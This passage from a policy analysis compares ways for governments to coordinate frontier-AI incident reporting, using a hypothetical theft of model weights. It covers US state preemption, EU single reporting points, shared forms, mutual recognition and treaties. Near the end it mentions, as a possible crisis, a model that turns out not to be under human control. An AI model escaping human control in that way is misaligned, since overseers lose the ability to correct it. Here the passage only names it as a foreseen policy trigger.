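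*Designing escalation criteria* proposes three conditions that would together justify a report before any harm:

- there is little time to intervene;
- severe and irreversible harm is likely without action;
- no single organisation can see both the source of the risk and the harm that results.

Stolen weights seem to meet the first and third conditions. The developer knows about the theft, and a hospital in Melbourne might know it is under attack, but neither could connect the theft to the attack without help. The second condition depends on the model and the thief, so officials would have to judge it case by case. This may be harder than making every theft of frontier weights reportable, as Arnold and Llerena suggest.

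Many countries have no AI law at all. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) found that as of May 2026 only the EU, California and New York had passed AI-specific requirements to report incidents. Illinois has since done so too. The count leaves out China's requirement that providers report illegal content, but it fairly reflects how few governments would hear about an incident directly from a developer.

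### Overriding state laws in the United States

The fiercest argument about overlap concerns American states rather than countries. The Trump administration wants Congress to pre-empt state AI laws. Its framework of 20 March 2026 would leave states their general laws on fraud and child protection, but they "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). White House adviser David Sacks said the aim was to avoid 50 different regimes. Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade association, argues that inconsistent rules cost small businesses the most and could drive some services out of a state. He cites online safety laws that require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it.

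Opponents of federal preemption say that states have acted because Congress has not. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected to a proposed three-year ban on state rules, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Fiefia accepts that catastrophic risks crossing state lines are a federal matter. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and leave courts to resolve direct contradictions. Butler (2025) claims in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* that there is no evidence AI companies can't comply with existing state laws.

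Butler's claim is hard to refute for frontier developers, since the three state acts share a template and the cost figures are missing. Schruers's strongest example concerns websites of all kinds. In the theft, pre-emption would spare the developer no reports, because the state acts require none. The FRONTIER Act, still a bill, would add one by requiring developers to report any theft of frontier weights within 72 hours. Fiefia's point about speed also applies to some extent, as a three-year ban could keep in place a federal definition that proved as narrow as California's.

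So far the administration has not overridden any state law. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI rules. An executive order that December created a Justice Department task force to sue states and put some of their broadband funding at risk, but it can't repeal a state statute. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement that would treat some state AI laws as pre-empted when they conflict with federal rules. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI had sued over Colorado's AI law, but the state replaced it in May before any court ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

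In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft with a three-year freeze on state rules about how companies build AI. Their FRONTIER Act, from July, would override fewer state rules. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections and take control in January. Trahan, a Democrat, now wants a federal "floor" that would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reported on 1 December that Obernolte, a Republican, had not signed on to her changes.

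A federal floor would raise the minimum without guaranteeing uniform rules. Someone would have to decide which law is stricter. If a state required reports within 24 hours but only after an injury, and the federal act allowed 72 hours but covered every theft, neither would be clearly stricter. A legislature could avoid that dispute by requiring the laws to be compared duty by duty, but companies would then have to follow a mixture of the two.

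None of these versions would affect what the developer owes Brussels, or what it may owe Canberra.

### Agreement on four measures

CSIS compared nine frameworks: six state bills, the EU Code's safety chapter, the voluntary Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine call for developers to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess their models' risks and take measures to reduce them. All but Anthropic's also call for protecting the model and its weights. A company can therefore probably write one document and adapt it for each authority.

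CSIS doubts that the EU exported these ideas. It points out that the 10^26 threshold comes from a 2023 US executive order, and that many people worked on more than one of the texts. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported California's vetoed bill SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU's Code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford helped write both the Code and the report behind SB 53. Largely the same companies also lobbied in each jurisdiction.

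Agreement between governments looks more achievable because the drafters already know one another and the texts are similar. The similarity is weaker evidence that the four measures work, since the nine frameworks share too many contributors to count as nine independent judgments. CSIS calls the common measures a minimum that the parties could accept. It also cites a rating by SaferAI, a group that grades companies' risk management, in which the best company scored 34 percent.

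The agreement is weakest on incident reporting, which the theft would test. Reporting is not among the four measures, and CSIS found that the frameworks that do require it set different deadlines and cover different harms.

### Single reporting points and shared forms

The simplest remedy for duplicate reports is a single place to send them. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act provides for one such platform, run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A manufacturer files there once, and the platform sends the report to the responsible national authority and ENISA at the same time. This removes the need to find the right office in each country, but companies must still report the same information.

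The European Commission proposed a broader version in its Digital Omnibus in November 2025. According to Mondaq's *EU Proposes Sweeping Reforms To The GDPR, Cookie Rules, Data Act*, companies would use one entry point, also run by ENISA, for reports under NIS2, the privacy law, the financial-sector law DORA and two others, but not the AI Act. If the thieves in the example had also taken personal data, the developer could file its NIS2 and privacy reports together but would still report to the AI Office separately. The proposal is not yet law, though member states' ministers agreed their position on simpler cyber reporting in October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

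Agenda Digitale's *Cyber, Europa divisa* describes a joint paper in which Italy, France, Germany, Spain, the Netherlands and Sweden objected to the entry point. They argued that national channels already work, that an EU layer might add an interface instead of removing one, and that most reporting companies hardly operate across borders. These arguments are weak for frontier developers, which are few and sell across borders. The governments also feared that a central store of reports would attract attackers. That concern applies strongly to AI, because a report explaining how someone stole one model's weights would interest anyone who wanted to steal another's.

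The United States has moved slowly on the same idea. The Department of Homeland Security worked on the problem with 33 federal agencies, and its 2023 report made eight recommendations and suggested a single web portal, according to The Record's *DHS floats single cyber incident reporting portal*. Congress meant CIRCIA to replace much of the patchwork of reporting rules. "We wanted this to be the one, not just one another one," Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, said in June 2026. According to Federal News Network's *CISA revives push toward long-awaited cyber incident reporting rules* (2026), critics think the draft rule conflicts with dozens of sector rules.

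Under the proposed rule, a company that has reported to another agency does not have to report to CISA as well, but only if the two agencies have an agreement to share information. As of June, officials had given few details of progress on those agreements. These agencies all belong to one government, so a reporting portal shared by the United States, the European Union and Australia would probably take longer.

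A shared form is easier, since nobody has to give up control of their own reports. American industry has asked for a common form under CIRCIA. For frontier AI, officials could base the form on the first report under the EU Code. California requires less information, so a company could submit the same report there. Standard terms would also help an agency match accounts from different sources. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House* (2026), CISA added questions to its voluntary form in November based on MITRE ATT&CK, a standard vocabulary for attackers' methods, so that it could spot related incidents. A shared form can't help in the theft, however, because most authorities have no right to any report.

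### Mutual recognition

Mutual recognition would go further than a shared form. The three state acts already allow a version of it where a federal reporting rule is equivalent. Recognition works best between laws of similar strictness. California would risk little by accepting a report written for the EU, but if the Commission accepted compliance with SB 53 as proof of adequate cybersecurity, it would no longer judge a developer's controls for itself.

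Mutual recognition can take many years. In 1998 the EU and the United States agreed to recognise each other's inspections of drug factories, but the arrangement began to work only in 2017, after each side had assessed the other's inspectors. Both had decades of inspection records to examine, whereas no government has comparable records for frontier laboratories. For now, governments could recognise something smaller, such as a single evaluation of a particular model. The Australian committee suggested something close to this for laboratories that train abroad.

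### Sharing reports between governments

A regulator that has the report could pass it on to others. Article 78(5) of the AI Act, which already applies, lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries, provided they have arrangements to keep it secret. Arnold and Llerena want the United States and its close allies to use this provision. In the example, the AI Office could warn Australia within a week of the theft, even though Australia has no reporting law.

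The article refers to regulatory authorities, which may be an obstacle because Australia's planned AI regulator doesn't exist yet, and neither the British AI Security Institute nor the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation regulates anyone. Lawyers could find a way around this, perhaps by having the report sent to a cybersecurity agency. Developers may object more strongly than lawyers, because a company that reports to Brussels can roughly predict what the Commission will do with the information, but not what a prosecutor elsewhere would do with a copy. Any arrangement should probably limit both the use and the publication of shared reports.

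AI safety institutes could also share incident data. After an incident involving the chatbot Grok, a contributor to Just Security proposed that the institutes, including China's, commit to exchanging such data within 24 to 48 hours, which would be faster than any treaty body. But an institute can share only what it knows, and developers that let institutes test their models by agreement might disclose less if every finding reached Beijing within two days. A network of allied institutes and the AI Office, which has legal powers to demand information, seems more workable.

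### Why a treaty is unlikely soon

Unlike the other remedies, a treaty could give foreign inspectors a standing right to enter a laboratory, so they wouldn't need the host government's consent each time. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, though the Just Security piece warns against waiting a decade for ratification. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in 2024, sets no security controls or reporting deadlines for developers. Eleven states from outside the Council helped negotiate it, and Schwab and colleagues note that none was African.

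Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in the Chatham House think tank paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, argue that binding international agreement is blocked because private companies hold the information about what models can do, international institutions can't enforce what states sign, and rival powers can't trust each other to respect limits on a technology with military uses. Summits are unlikely to overcome this. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) predicted that February's New Delhi summit, with perhaps a quarter of a million visitors, would be too crowded to produce a meaningful agreement.

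Wilkinson and colleagues expect rapid progress only after a crisis, such as AI failures that freeze financial markets or a model that turns out not to be under human control. They advise governments to prepare draft commitments in advance and to keep technical experts in contact with officials.

Their explanation is convincing for limits on what states may build. It applies less to reporting, because the United States, the EU and Australia are not military rivals and would all want to know about stolen weights. A crisis could also push governments apart. The American export order of June cut off allies' users along with everyone else's.

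Schwab and colleagues describe a slower alternative, in which voluntary commitments become shared tests and market expectations that work much like regulation. The practitioner Hodes calls this "convergence through practice". The four common measures could be an early case. But companies do not yet have a shared practice of reporting stolen weights, and a company that would prefer to keep a theft quiet has little reason to start one. A few allies could agree that each will require companies to report such thefts and will share the reports with the others. This short agreement would need no inspectors or new institution, and Britain, which holds the G20 presidency in 2027, could propose it.
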